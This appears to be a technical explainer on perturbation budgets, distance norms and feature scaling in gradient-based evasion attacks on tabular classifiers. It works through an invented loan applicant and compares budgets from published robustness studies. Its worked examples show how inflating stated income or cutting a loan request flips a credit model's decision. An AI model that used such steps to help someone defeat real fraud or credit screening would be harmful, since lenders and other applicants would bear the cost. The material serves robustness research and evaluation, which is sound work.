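# Perturbation budgets and distance norms for gradient attacks on tabular data

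## Gradient attacks on tables and the limit placed on them

A tabular classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a row of a table, such as a loan application or a record of network traffic, to a class. An evasion attack changes the row so that the trained model assigns the wrong class, without altering the model or its training data. A gradient attack uses calculus to work out which way to nudge each input to increase the model's error. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to find such changes for malicious PDF files and found the detectors easy to evade.

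If an attack can change the input without limit, its success may not reveal an error in the model. Anyone can turn a refused loan application into an approved one by replacing every field with a rich applicant's values, and approval would then be correct. Researchers therefore limit how far the attack can move the input, and test whether the model makes a mistake within that limit, called the perturbation budget.

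Take an invented lender that records five fields per application. None of these figures come from real data.

| Field | Possible values | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $0 to $2,000,000 | $60,000 |
| Loan amount | $1,000 to $40,000 | $9,000 |
| Open accounts | 0 to 80 | 5.5 |
| Home ownership | rent, mortgage, own | none |
| Phone verified | yes, no | none |

Suppose a loan applicant reports an income of $48,000, asks to borrow $22,000, has 14 open accounts, rents, and has no verified phone. The lender's model correctly predicts that the applicant would default, and the applicant wants it to predict repayment instead.

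### Perturbation, norm and budget

Models usually work on encoded columns rather than on dollar amounts. Here the lender standardises the three numeric columns (it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation), so one unit is one standard deviation. It one-hot encodes home ownership as three columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the other two. The perturbation, δ, lists the changes the attack makes, with one entry per encoded column. If the applicant claims $30,000 more income, asks to borrow $4,500 less and closes two accounts, δ has the entries 0.5, −0.5 and −0.36, and zeros elsewhere.

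A norm turns that list into a single size. L-infinity takes the largest entry, ignoring signs, which gives 0.5. L2 takes the root of the summed squares, about 0.80, and L1 the sum of the absolute entries, 1.36. L0 is only loosely a norm: it counts the changed entries, here 3. The budget is the condition

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where the double bars stand for the chosen norm and ε is the largest size allowed. The applicant's change fits an L-infinity budget of 0.5 and breaks an L2 budget of 0.5, so nobody can interpret a published ε without knowing the norm and the units.

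### The PGD loop

The standard gradient attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used on image classifiers. Write L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the true class y. Each round of the attack computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

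The gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss changes as each column increases. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, moving each column up or down by the step size α. If this step carries the row outside the budget, the projection Π moves it to the nearest point inside. Under L-infinity, this means cutting any change larger than ε back to ε. The attack then repeats these steps. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran ten rounds of a variant on financial data. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) ran up to a hundred rounds of a version adapted to tables.

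Suppose the lender uses a linear model that adds the weighted columns into a default score and refuses applications that score above zero. The weights are −0.9 for income, 0.7 for loan amount and 0.4 for open accounts, and the applicant's score is 0.6. For simplicity, the attack leaves home ownership and the phone field unchanged. With α = 0.2 and an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the first step adds $12,000 to income and subtracts $1,800 from the loan amount and 1.1 from the number of open accounts. The score falls by 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 0.4, to 0.2. After the second step, the score is −0.2 and the model approves the application. A third step would bring each change to 0.6, and the projection would cut it back to 0.5.

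Against a linear model, the attacker needs only one step of the loop. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single step of size ε in the sign direction is exactly the worst case, shifting the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Repeating the step helps against neural networks, where the gradient changes as the row moves. Mądry and colleagues also restarted the loop from many random points inside the budget and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though their evidence came from images.

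Tree-based models such as XGBoost, common in finance, have no useful gradient, but they can be attacked through a substitute model that has one. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to imitate each target's output probabilities, ran a PGD-style attack on that network, and fed the altered rows to the real target.

### Valid rows

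At ε = 0.5 the loop tells the applicant to close 2.75 accounts, which nobody can do. A valid row respects the column types, the allowed ranges, the fields that the attacker cannot change and the known relations between columns. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, write these four kinds of rule together as Ω and let the attack choose only from perturbations that meet two conditions at once:

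‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω

In the invented table, a loan of $45,000 breaks a range rule, and a row with 0.5 under "rent" and 0.5 under "own" breaks a type rule. Real loan data also has rules about how columns relate to each other. In the Lending Club records that Zeng and colleagues used, the monthly instalment must match a repayment formula, and the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts. A lender's software can reject a record that breaks such a rule before the model scores it, so an invalid row is useless to the attacker even if the model would have misclassified it.

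A distance budget does not ensure that a changed row obeys the table's rules. Closing half an account is a small change but an impossible one, while raising a stated income from $48,000 to $1,900,000 is a large change that breaks no rule. The rules also make the search harder for a gradient method. On botnet traffic, with an L2 budget of 0.5, Simonetto and colleagues' constrained gradient attack did not lower the 96.1% accuracy of TabNet, a neural network. A slower attack that searches by trial and selection reduced it to zero under the same budget and rules. So when PGD fails on a table, rows that fool the model may still exist within the budget.

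### Why one number suits pixels and not columns

PGD builds on the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues that moves every pixel by the same amount. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explicitly states the assumption that the attack is equally strong in every dimension and that one constant, ε, limits the change in each.

Using the same limit for every input is reasonable for pixels, because they all measure the same thing on the same scale. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to smaller differences. Their best-known example used an ε of 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of the image. They went up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 for handwritten digits, because each pixel records little more than ink or no ink and people can still read the altered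 digits. Readers can check whether an image budget is reasonable by looking at the altered image.

Columns differ in scale. In raw units, an ε of 500 allows an extra $500 of income, which is trivial, but also 500 extra accounts in a column whose maximum is 80. Rescaling puts the columns in common units, though the number of dollars a given ε allows then depends on how the columns are rescaled.

Tabular features also differ in type, and some are categorical, so a change from renting to owning a home can't be made in small steps. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) ask whether changing the device used for a payment from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible, a question with no good answer.

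Columns also differ in how hard they are to change. Verifying a phone takes a few minutes and perhaps a prepaid SIM card, whereas becoming a homeowner requires a house or convincing forged documents. An attacker can hardly change some columns at all. Zeng and colleagues note that a fraudster may influence self-reported fields but cannot freely edit credit-bureau records.

Researchers have mostly kept the image convention anyway. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers that proposed attacks on tabular models and found that 34 relied on norms of this family. Nassiri and colleagues still gave every column of their network-traffic data the same L-infinity ε, between 0.05 and 0.50 standard deviations. They treated a successful attack as a weakness of the model on encoded data, which leaves open whether anyone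 could send such traffic.

### What the limit is supposed to mean

In image work, a small budget ε served several purposes at once, because a change too small to see also leaves the image's true class unchanged. In a table, a budget can serve one of these purposes without serving the others, so it may stand for any of three things.

A small distance may mean that a reviewer does not notice the change. This matters where people check the model's decisions by hand, as Simonetto and colleagues observe that banks do. They chose the L2 norm because it was the most established measure, and noted that nobody had tested the other measures of imperceptibility for tables against human judgement. Distance is at best a rough guide to what a loan officer will notice. The officer may miss an extra $30,000 of income in one file but notice it in another because a payslip contradicts it.

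The limit may mean that the true class stays the same, so that a changed prediction is an error. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one field differs, but the lender would be right to refuse the loan. For the invented applicant, overstating income doesn't improve the chance of repayment, but asking for $17,500 instead of $22,000 makes the loan easier to repay. If the request is reduced enough, approving it is no longer a mistake. Only 6 of the 53 papers in the review addressed whether the true class stays the same.

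The limit may also represent what the attacker can afford. Kireev and colleagues replace the norm with a function c(x, x′), the cost of turning row x into row x′, and require c(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε can be a sum of money. They don't require the true class to stay the same, because a successful fraud within the attacker's means is a threat whether or not the class changes. Ben-Tov and colleagues keep changes small and few, both to make them less conspicuous and as a proxy for lower cost.

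The three readings can give very different limits for the same field. A forged payslip costs about the same whether it shows $54,000 or $78,000, so a budget based on cost might allow both figures, while one based on a reviewer's suspicion might allow only the lower figure.

### Measuring success, and one row at three budgets

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified rows that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked rows that the model still classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack or a weaker model. Suppose the lender's model is right on 800 of 1,000 applications, and an attack on those 800 turns 200 into errors. The attack success rate is 25% and robust accuracy is 75%. As Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, the two add up to 100% only when the model classified every attacked row correctly before the attack.

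Measures of attack success differ between papers. Ben-Tov and colleagues divide all misclassified rows by all test rows, so the 200 rows misclassified before the attack would count as successes if they stayed misclassified, and the same attack would score 40%. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, use "attack success rate" only for attacks that force one particular class. Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid row as correctly classified, so only valid rows can lower their robust accuracy.

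Whichever distance measure a paper uses, its result applies only to the ε tested. The table below shows the strongest attack on the invented applicant at three L-infinity budgets, measured in standard deviations. The applicant can close only a whole number of accounts.

| ε | Stated income | Loan requested | Open accounts | Default score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $54,000 | $21,100 | 14 | 0.44 | refuse |
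| 0.3 | $66,000 | $19,300 | 13 | 0.05 | refuse |
| 0.5 | $78,000 | $17,500 | 12 | −0.35 | approve |

The model is robust on this row at ε = 0.1 and 0.3 but not at 0.5. The decision flips at about 0.33. It would flip at 0.30 if the attack could close fractions of an account, and at 0.375 if the lender took the number of accounts from a credit bureau, so that the applicant could not alter it. A test at only ε = 0.35 would therefore find the model robust only if the applicant could not alter the number of accounts.

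The budget affects the accuracy of real models just as much. Simonetto and colleagues ran their combined gradient and search attack on a neural network that detects phishing web addresses. The network correctly identifies 93.3% of phishing addresses when not under attack. Its robust accuracy was 81.4% at an L2 budget of 0.25, 58.0% at 0.5 and 16.1% at 1.0.

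## Converting a budget into changes in each column

A published ε is usually a number in scaled units. To learn what it lets an attacker do to a particular column, undo the scaling. Min-max scaling subtracts the column's minimum and divides by its range R, the maximum minus the minimum:

scaled value = (x − minimum) / R

A change of ε in the scaled column is therefore a change of ε·R in the original column. Standardisation divides by the standard deviation σ instead, so the same ε becomes a change of ε·σ. The subtraction doesn't affect the size of the change, because it shifts the old and new values equally.

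Under an L-infinity budget every column can use its full allowance at once. At ε = 0.1 the invented lender's applicants get these allowances:

| Field | Range R | Standard deviation σ | Allowed change, min-max | Allowed change, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $2,000,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 | $6,000 |
| Loan amount | $39,000 | $9,000 | $3,900 | $900 |
| Open accounts | 80 | 5.5 | 8 | 0.55 |

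The applicant who earns $48,000 could claim $248,000 under the min-max budget but only $54,000 under the standardised one. The standardised attack fails, as before, but the min-max attack moves the default score to −3.29, far past the threshold for approval. The decision flips at an ε of about 0.016 in min-max units, compared with 0.33 in standard deviations.

The budget and the model's inputs can be in different units. Ben-Tov and colleagues normalise their networks' inputs with training-data statistics but bound each numeric feature by a share of its range R, from x − ε·R to x + ε·R. They also multiply each step of the attack by R, so that a step covers one hundredth of the allowance in every column, and income and the number of accounts reach their limits at the same pace. With one fixed step in raw units, the attack would use up the allowance for accounts before income had moved much.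 They call their measure "standardized-ℓ∞", although dividing by the range is min-max scaling. Taking the name literally would give the wrong dollar amounts, so it is safer to calculate them from the formula.

### The conversion factor

Setting the two allowances equal, ε(min-max)·R = ε(standardised)·σ, gives

ε(min-max) = ε(standardised) · σ/R

The ratio σ/R depends on how values are distributed in the column. If they are spread evenly over the range, the variance is R²/12, so σ is R/√12 and the ratio is about 0.289. The ratio is largest when half the rows sit at each end of the range, where it reaches 0.5. At the same ε, a min-max budget therefore allows at least twice as much change as a standardised one in every column.

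Skewed columns have much smaller ratios. In the invented table, the ratio is 0.23 for loan amount, 0.07 for open accounts and 0.03 for income. Because the ratios differ, no single standardised ε reproduces a min-max budget. A min-max ε of 0.1 equals 0.43 standard deviations of loan amount, 1.5 of open accounts and 3.3 of income. The scaler therefore determines how far each column can change relative to the others, even when nobody has deliberately weighted them.

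The difference shows when researchers set a budget in one unit and measure the result in another. In *TabAttackBench* (2025), He, Ouyang and colleagues scaled numeric columns to between 0 and 1 and ran attacks on 11 datasets. They also scored each attack's "sensitivity" by dividing every column's change by that column's standard deviation and adding up the results. The score comes from *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024), which adapted an idea from image research to pick out changes in columns with narrow distributions. For the invented applicant, the full min-max change at ε = 0.1 scores 5.2, of which income contributes 3.3, while the full standardised change scores 0.3.

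### One extreme record

The minimum and maximum each come from a single row. Suppose the lender has 100,000 records, and the two highest incomes are $2,000,000 and $500,000. Deleting the top record cuts the allowance at ε = 0.1 from $200,000 to $50,000 for every applicant, including those who earn $30,000. The top record may be a mistake, such as a $200,000 income entered with an extra zero.

Deleting that record while keeping the same weights also makes the model seem more than twice as robust, though its predictions don't change. The applicant's decision now flips at a min-max ε of about 0.038 instead of 0.016.

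Under standardisation, the effect of one extreme row is small only if the table is large. If the other rows have an average income of $70,000 and a standard deviation of $60,000, the $2,000,000 record raises the standard deviation by about $300 in a table of 100,000 rows. In a table of 2,000 rows, it raises the standard deviation by about $14,000, and every applicant's allowance grows by almost a quarter.

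Single rows can have the same effect in real loan data. For the public Lending Club records, Simonetto and colleagues set each feature's limits at the smallest and largest values among 915,000 training loans. Using those limits as the range of a min-max budget would let one borrower's stated income set the allowance for the other 914,999. A quick check is to divide a column's range by the distance between its quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the rows). An evenly spread column gives 2. If the invented lender's income quartiles are $32,000 and $88,000, income gives about 36, a sign that its range is a poor guide to ordinary applicants' incomes.

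### Clipping, quantiles, logarithms and separate limits

Several other units reduce the influence of outliers, but each has a drawback. To compare them, suppose the applicant's income of $48,000 is at the 45th percentile, meaning that 45% of applicants earn that much or less. Let the 55th percentile be $58,000, the 95th $180,000 and the 99th $300,000. The table shows how much two applicants could add to their incomes at ε = 0.1.

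| Unit of the budget | Applicant on $48,000 | Applicant on $180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Range clipped at the 99th percentile | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Standard deviation | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Percentile rank | $10,000 | $1,820,000 |
| Natural logarithm | $5,000 | $18,900 |

**Clipping** treats every income above a cap as equal to the cap. If the lender clips only when calculating the range, the model doesn't change, and the few applicants above the cap have scaled values above 1. If the lender also clips the model's inputs, incomes of $300,000 and $2,000,000 become the same input. Moving the cap to the 95th percentile would cut the allowance from $30,000 to $18,000.

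Clipping the inputs doesn't replace a sensible budget. Zeng and colleagues tested a defence that clips numeric values more than three standard deviations from the mean before they reach the model. For the invented lender, that cap would be $250,000, so the applicant's inflated claim of $248,000 would pass unchanged.

**Quantile ranges** measure a change by how many other rows it overtakes. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, proposed this unit with tree models in mind, because their training data often arrive unscaled. Write F(x) for the share of training rows at or below x, and F⁻¹ for the reverse step, from a share back to a value. They let each feature move within

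F⁻¹(F(x) − ε) to F⁻¹(F(x) + ε)

To estimate F, they sort the training values, give each its percentile and interpolate between them. An applicant at the 45th percentile can move anywhere between the 35th and the 55th. An applicant at the 95th percentile can move up to the highest income on record, so the outlier again determines how far up applicants in the top tenth of the table can move.

When many rows share one value, the effect of a quantile budget also depends on how the software ranks ties. Suppose 80% of applicants have no missed payments. If the software ranks them at the 80th percentile, an ε of 0.1 lets them reach the 90th. If it ranks them at the bottom, the same ε isn't enough to change their value.

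Castiglione and colleagues tested ε at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Even 0.2 allows more than small perturbations, since random changes within that budget cut the accuracy of an XGBoost model on the Adult Salary data from 85.3% to 44.7%. Their attack cut it to 0.8% with the same budget.

Definitions of quantile budgets also vary. The documentation for *RIME Adversarial*, a commercial testing tool from Robust Intelligence, lists both a range budget and a quantile budget. It describes the quantile ε as a deviation above and below the 50th percentile, so ε can't exceed 0.5. Castiglione and colleagues start from the percentile of the row's own value, so an ε of 0.8 is still meaningful.

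On a **logarithmic** scale, equal steps are equal percentage changes. If ln x may change by up to ε in either direction, x may be multiplied or divided by up to e^ε, so ε = 0.1 allows an increase of up to 10.5% or a decrease of up to 9.5%. This suits columns such as income, where an extra $6,000 matters more to someone earning $20,000 than to someone earning $500,000. Castiglione and colleagues use a similar method in their search. They multiply a feature by a random factor instead of adding a random amount, which keeps the noise proportional to the value.

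Zero has no logarithm, so the usual transform is ln(1 + x), but at ε = 0.1 this lets an applicant with no income claim only about 11 cents. Rescaling the column after taking logarithms also changes the budget. The invented incomes run from 0 to 14.5 in ln(1 + x), so an ε of 0.1 after min-max scaling is a step of 1.45, which multiplies income by more than four. If the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.74, an ε of 0.1 after standardisation raises income by less than 8%. "Log-transformed, ε = 0.1" alone therefore doesn't specify how much income can change.

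**Per-feature limits** give each column its own limit instead of applying a shared rule. The lender might allow changes of up to $10,000 in income, $5,000 in the loan amount and two in the number of accounts, because its staff know what applicants can plausibly misstate. Dividing each change by its own limit produces an ordinary L-infinity budget with ε = 1, so existing gradient attacks work unchanged. However, someone must justify every limit, and readers can't compare the result with another study from ε alone. These drawbacks are minor when attackers can alter only a handful of columns. With hundreds of columns, a scaling rule has to set most of the limits, and staff can override it where σ/R is very small or the allowance is plainly absurd.

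### Where the minimum and maximum come from

A column's range can come from recorded data or from real-world limits. In the botnet data that Simonetto and colleagues used, a packet can hold at most 1,500 bytes. A percentage must lie between 0 and 100. These limits are the same whatever values a sample contains. Income has no natural maximum, so its range has to come from the data or from a cap.

A column's observed range tends to widen as the table grows, while its standard deviation stabilises. For a bell-shaped column, σ/R is about 0.15 with 1,000 rows and 0.10 with a million. Which rows are sampled matters far more for a column with a few extreme values. Zeng and colleagues worked with a tenth of the Lending Club records and trained on 60% of that tenth, so any one extreme loan had about a 6% chance of being in their training rows. They standardised their columns, which avoids most of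 the problem. A team that min-max scaled the same sample could get a very different budget from one that scaled the full file.

Standard deviations also depend on which rows are used to compute them. In each run, Nassiri and colleagues fitted the scaler to 2,000 rows, half of them attack traffic, and they repeated each experiment five times. Where attack traffic differs sharply from normal traffic, that balance changes the standard deviation and therefore how many packets or bytes ε represents. The researchers also clipped each altered feature to its range in the attacked sample, so the outer limits would differ slightly for a different set of rows at the same ε.

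New rows can fall outside the training range. If the highest training income is $2,000,000 and a test applicant earns $2,500,000, the scaled value is 1.25. At ε = 0.1, the attack may move it between 1.15 and 1.35. If the software also clips every value to between 0 and 1, no value satisfies both limits. Clipping the scaled income to 1 changes it by 0.25, which already exceeds the budget.

The same mismatch can make a genuine row invalid. Simonetto and colleagues assume that every real record satisfies the table's rules, but a test loan with a value outside the training range breaks the range rule before the attack changes anything. If the attack can't bring the value back into range, the row counts as correctly classified, which slightly inflates the model's measured accuracy under attack.

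This happens more often when the training set is small. With n training rows drawn at random from the same source, a test value exceeds their maximum with probability 1/(n + 1). With 915,000 Lending Club training loans and 305,000 test loans, an average of about a third of one test value per column would exceed the maximum. The breast cancer data in the benchmark by He and colleagues have 398 training rows, 114 test rows and 30 numeric columns. If the scaler saw only the training rows, about 17 test values would fall above the maximum or below the minimum of their column. The tester can widen the range to a domain limit, or leave such values as they are and bound only their change. Clipping them before the attack is also defensible if the deployed model clips its inputs in the same way.

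### What published budgets allow

Recent studies use budgets that look alike but permit very different changes. The last column of the table below applies each budget to the invented lender's income field, for the applicant earning $48,000. The entry for the percentile budget assumes that the 65th percentile is $71,000.

| Study | Unit | Norm | ε | Income the applicant could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
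| Ben-Tov and colleagues | share of range | L-infinity | 1/30 | $66,700 |
| He and colleagues | min-max | L-infinity | 0.01 to 1 | $20,000 to the column's maximum |
| Zeng and colleagues | standard deviations | L-infinity | 0.1 | $6,000 |
| Nassiri and colleagues | standard deviations | L-infinity | 0.05 to 0.50 | $3,000 to $30,000 |
| Castiglione and colleagues | percentile rank | limit on each feature | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | $23,000, $132,000, the column's maximum |
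| Simonetto and colleagues | not named with ε | L2 | 0.5 | $30,000 if standardised, $1,000,000 if min-max |

The smallest nonzero budget that He and colleagues tested, 0.01, allows more than three times as much extra income as Zeng and colleagues' budget of 0.1 standard deviations. Their largest, 1, places no limit on a numeric column beyond its own range. Ben-Tov and colleagues' budget of 1/30 allows eleven times as much as 0.1 standard deviations, even though 1/30 is the smaller number. They also ran a plain PGD attack for comparison, with a bound of 100. In standard deviations, that bound would be no limit, while in raw units it would allow a huge change in age but a trivial one in a bank balance.

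The L2 figures assume that the attacker uses the whole budget on income; spreading it over several columns leaves less for each. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack with ε = 0.5 and trained their defences at 0.3. They write the limit as δ < ε, which doesn't specify a norm, but L2 is likely because they kept the attack's default settings. The attack cut the share of defaulted Lending Club loans correctly flagged by TabPFNv2, a pretrained model for tables, from 59.7% to 9.0%. A lender can't tell from an ε of 0.5 whether that took the equivalent of $30,000 or $1,000,000 in extra stated income.

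Two studies can use the same norm and ε = 0.1 but allow their attackers very different changes. Zeng and colleagues let the attacker change each column by up to a tenth of its standard deviation, while He and colleagues, at the same setting in their sweep, allowed up to a tenth of its range. Against the invented lender, the first attacker can overstate income by $6,000 and fails, while the second can overstate it by $200,000 and succeeds easily. If the studies reported robust accuracies of 80% and 40%, those figures wouldn't show which model was more robust. To compare them, a reader would need the standard deviation and range of every column the attacker can change, or a list of the allowances in dollars and counts.

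## Choosing between L-infinity, L2, L1 and L0

Once the columns share a unit, the norm determines how an attack can divide its budget among them. Each norm measures changes differently, so each suits a different attacker.

**L-infinity** lets every column change by its full allowance at once. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) notes that, oddly, changing one corner pixel of an image by ε counts the same as changing every pixel by ε. The norm suits attacks by a program that can adjust all the features of its own network traffic at once, and tests against small errors in every sensor reading. It doesn't suit attacks by someone who must forge a separate document for each field.

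**L2** adds up squared changes, so doubling one change uses four times as much of the squared budget. It describes an attacker for whom small changes are nearly free and large ones are disproportionately expensive. Few real costs grow this way, and researchers tend to choose L2 for other reasons. Simonetto and colleagues, for example, say it suits both numerical and categorical features.

**L1** counts a one-unit change the same in every column, so the attacker puts the whole budget into the column where one unit moves the score most. **L0** counts how many fields change and ignores the size of each change. This is close to the situation of an applicant with a forged payslip, who changes one field and can enter any amount.

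With two columns, the allowed changes form a square under L-infinity, a circle under L2 and a diamond under L1. An L0 budget of one gives a cross, whose arms reach as far as the columns' ranges allow. Against a linear model, the attack moves to the point of the shape that shifts the score most. On the square this is a corner, where both columns have moved by the full ε. On the circle it is the point in line with the gradient, so each column moves in proportion to its gradient. On the diamond it is a tip, where only the column with the steepest gradient has moved. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) illustrates the same pattern on an image network, with changes spread over all pixels near L-infinity and over only a few near L1.

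### The smallest budget that fools a linear model

For a linear model, a short formula gives the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds. Write m for the margin, the distance between the row's score and the decision threshold, and g for the gradient, which in a linear model is just the list of weights. A perturbation δ moves the score by g·δ, the sum of each weight times its column's change. Hölder's inequality limits that movement:

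|g·δ| ≤ ‖g‖q · ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p names the norm of the budget, and ‖g‖q is the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of L-infinity is L1, the dual of L1 is L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual. Some perturbation always reaches the limit, so the attack succeeds as soon as ε·‖g‖q equals the margin:

smallest successful ε = m / ‖g‖q

With a margin of 1 and a gradient of (4, 3), the dual norm for L-infinity is 4 + 3 = 7, so the smallest ε is 1/7, or 0.143. For L2, the dual norm is √(16 + 9) = 5, which gives 0.2. For L1, it is the larger entry, 4, which gives 0.25. The L-infinity attack moves both columns by 0.143, the L2 attack moves them by 0.16 and 0.12, and the L1 attack moves only the steeper column, by 0.25. All three values describe the same model and row, so a smallest ε of 0.25 in L1 doesn't indicate a more robust model than 0.143 in L-infinity.

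*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives the best perturbation for every norm in this family. Each column moves in the direction of its gradient's sign, by an amount proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power q − 1. This power is 0 under L-infinity, so all columns move equally, and 1 under L2. Under L1 it is infinite, so only the steepest column moves. If several columns tie for steepest, any split of the movement among them works equally well.

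The invented applicant has a margin of 0.6, and the weights are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 per standard deviation, ignoring signs. If the attack can close fractions of an account, the formula gives:

| Norm | Dual norm | Smallest ε | Extra income | Cut in loan | Accounts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2.00 | 0.30 | $18,000 | $2,700 | 1.65 |
| L2 | 1.21 | 0.50 | $22,200 | $2,600 | 0.90 |
| L1 | 0.90 | 0.67 | $40,000 | none | none |

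The formula doesn't cover L0, and an L0 budget doesn't distinguish a near miss from a confident refusal. Changing one field is enough to get this applicant approved, whether through $40,000 more income, about $7,700 less borrowing or nine closed accounts. But one field would also be enough for an applicant with five times the margin, who would claim an extra $200,000 in income.

The scaler affects how much the choice of norm matters. In min-max units the weights become 30 for income, 5.8 for accounts and 3.0 for the loan, because income's range is much larger than its standard deviation. The smallest successful ε is then 0.015 in L-infinity, 0.0195 in L2 and 0.020 in L1. These values are close because all three attacks rely mainly on income. They would be identical if the model used only one column, and they differ most when many columns have similar gradients.

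The formula also counts honest changes, such as asking for a smaller loan, as attacks. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) deals with this by defining a "strong" adversarial example, which must also stay within a separate limit on movement along the direction that carries the real signal. The lender can take a simpler approach and hold the loan amount fixed. The smallest ε then rises to 0.46 in L-infinity and 0.61 in L2. It stays at 0.67 in L1 because the L1 attack doesn't change the loan amount.

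For a neural network, the formula gives only a first estimate. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, use the same dual-norm term as an approximation for small ε. To measure the smallest successful perturbation for each image, they run an attack repeatedly, lowering ε after a success and raising it after a failure, to narrow the interval. The result is an upper bound on the smallest successful perturbation, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller ε.

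### How the number of columns changes the budget

An L2 budget of ε lets one column move by ε if no others move, but if d columns move equally, each can move by only ε/√d. At ε = 0.5 in min-max units, a column that moves alone can move by half its range. The table shows how far each column can move under an even split, and how much more that split changes the score than moving one column by the full ε, if all columns have the same weight.

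| Columns sharing the budget | Change in each, as a share of its range | Effect on the score, compared with one column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 28 | 0.094 | 5.3 times |
| 63 | 0.063 | 7.9 times |
| 186 | 0.037 | 13.6 times |
| 756 | 0.018 | 27.5 times |

In a wider table, the same L2 budget allows changes that are harder to spot in any one column but have more effect together. With equal weights, the total effect grows with √d under L2 and with d under L-infinity, but doesn't grow under L1. In practice the growth is usually slower, because a model with more columns tends to put less weight on each.

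Only columns the attacker can alter should count towards d. If an attacker can change 45 of 186 columns, an even split at ε = 0.5 lets each of them change by 0.075 of its range, twice as much as if all 186 counted.

Papers often use the same L2 budget for tables with very different numbers of columns. Simonetto and colleagues set ε to 0.5 for all four of their datasets, including the phishing data with its 63 features. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) used a radius of 0.4 for loan records, two kinds of network traffic and sensor readings from two water plants. Its attack on individual rows succeeded on 97.8% of rows in the medical-device traffic but only 25.6% in the water distribution data. Some of that gap may come from the number and scaling of the columns, so it doesn't show that the water distribution model is more robust.

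### Five attacks on five tables

Experiments on real data show the effect of width and how results differ between norms. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He et al.) tested five attacks on two linear models and a small neural network, using data on incomes (Adult), German credit records, reoffending risk (COMPAS), diabetes and breast cancer. Two attacks, PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), had an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The other three, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) and LowProFool, had no budget and searched for the smallest L2 change that would fool the model.

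If FGSM moves all d numeric columns by 0.3, the L2 size of the change is 0.3·√d, which is 0.60 for the four numeric columns of Adult, 0.85 for the eight of the diabetes data and 1.64 for the thirty of the breast cancer data. The averages measured against logistic regression were slightly lower, at 0.56, 0.78 and 1.53, probably because some values were already near the end of their range. The same L-infinity budget therefore allowed almost three times as much L2 distance in the widest table as in the narrowest.

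The study scored each attack on four properties. Proximity is the L2 or L-infinity size of the change, and sparsity is the number of altered features. Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a change as larger when it goes against the way the columns usually vary together. Sensitivity measures changes relative to each column's standard deviation. These are the results for logistic regression on the diabetes data, which has eight features:

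| Attack | Success rate | Features changed | L2 | L-infinity | Deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 75.0% | 7.4 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.138 | 1.69 |
| PGD | 75.0% | 7.4 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.138 | 1.69 |
| C&W | 75.0% | 8.0 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.033 | 0.29 |
| DeepFool | 78.1% | 7.4 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.050 | 0.48 |
| LowProFool | 75.8% | 7.4 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.137 | 1.35 |

C&W matched PGD's success rate with a quarter of the L2 distance and half the L-infinity distance, so a budget of 0.3 was far more than was needed to fool this model. The success rates of FGSM, PGD and DeepFool were also within three percentage points of each model's ordinary accuracy on every dataset. The simplest explanation is that these attacks reversed nearly every prediction, including the wrong ones, which then became right. If so, the budget was too large to show which model is harder to fool.

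The choice of norm can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. LowProFool made slightly smaller changes than PGD in L2 but much larger ones in L-infinity, because it put more of its movement into a few columns. It still altered as many columns as PGD. On the breast cancer data, every attack changed nearly all 30 features. The geometry predicts this for L2, since minimising it makes the changes smaller but still moves every column whose gradient isn't zero.

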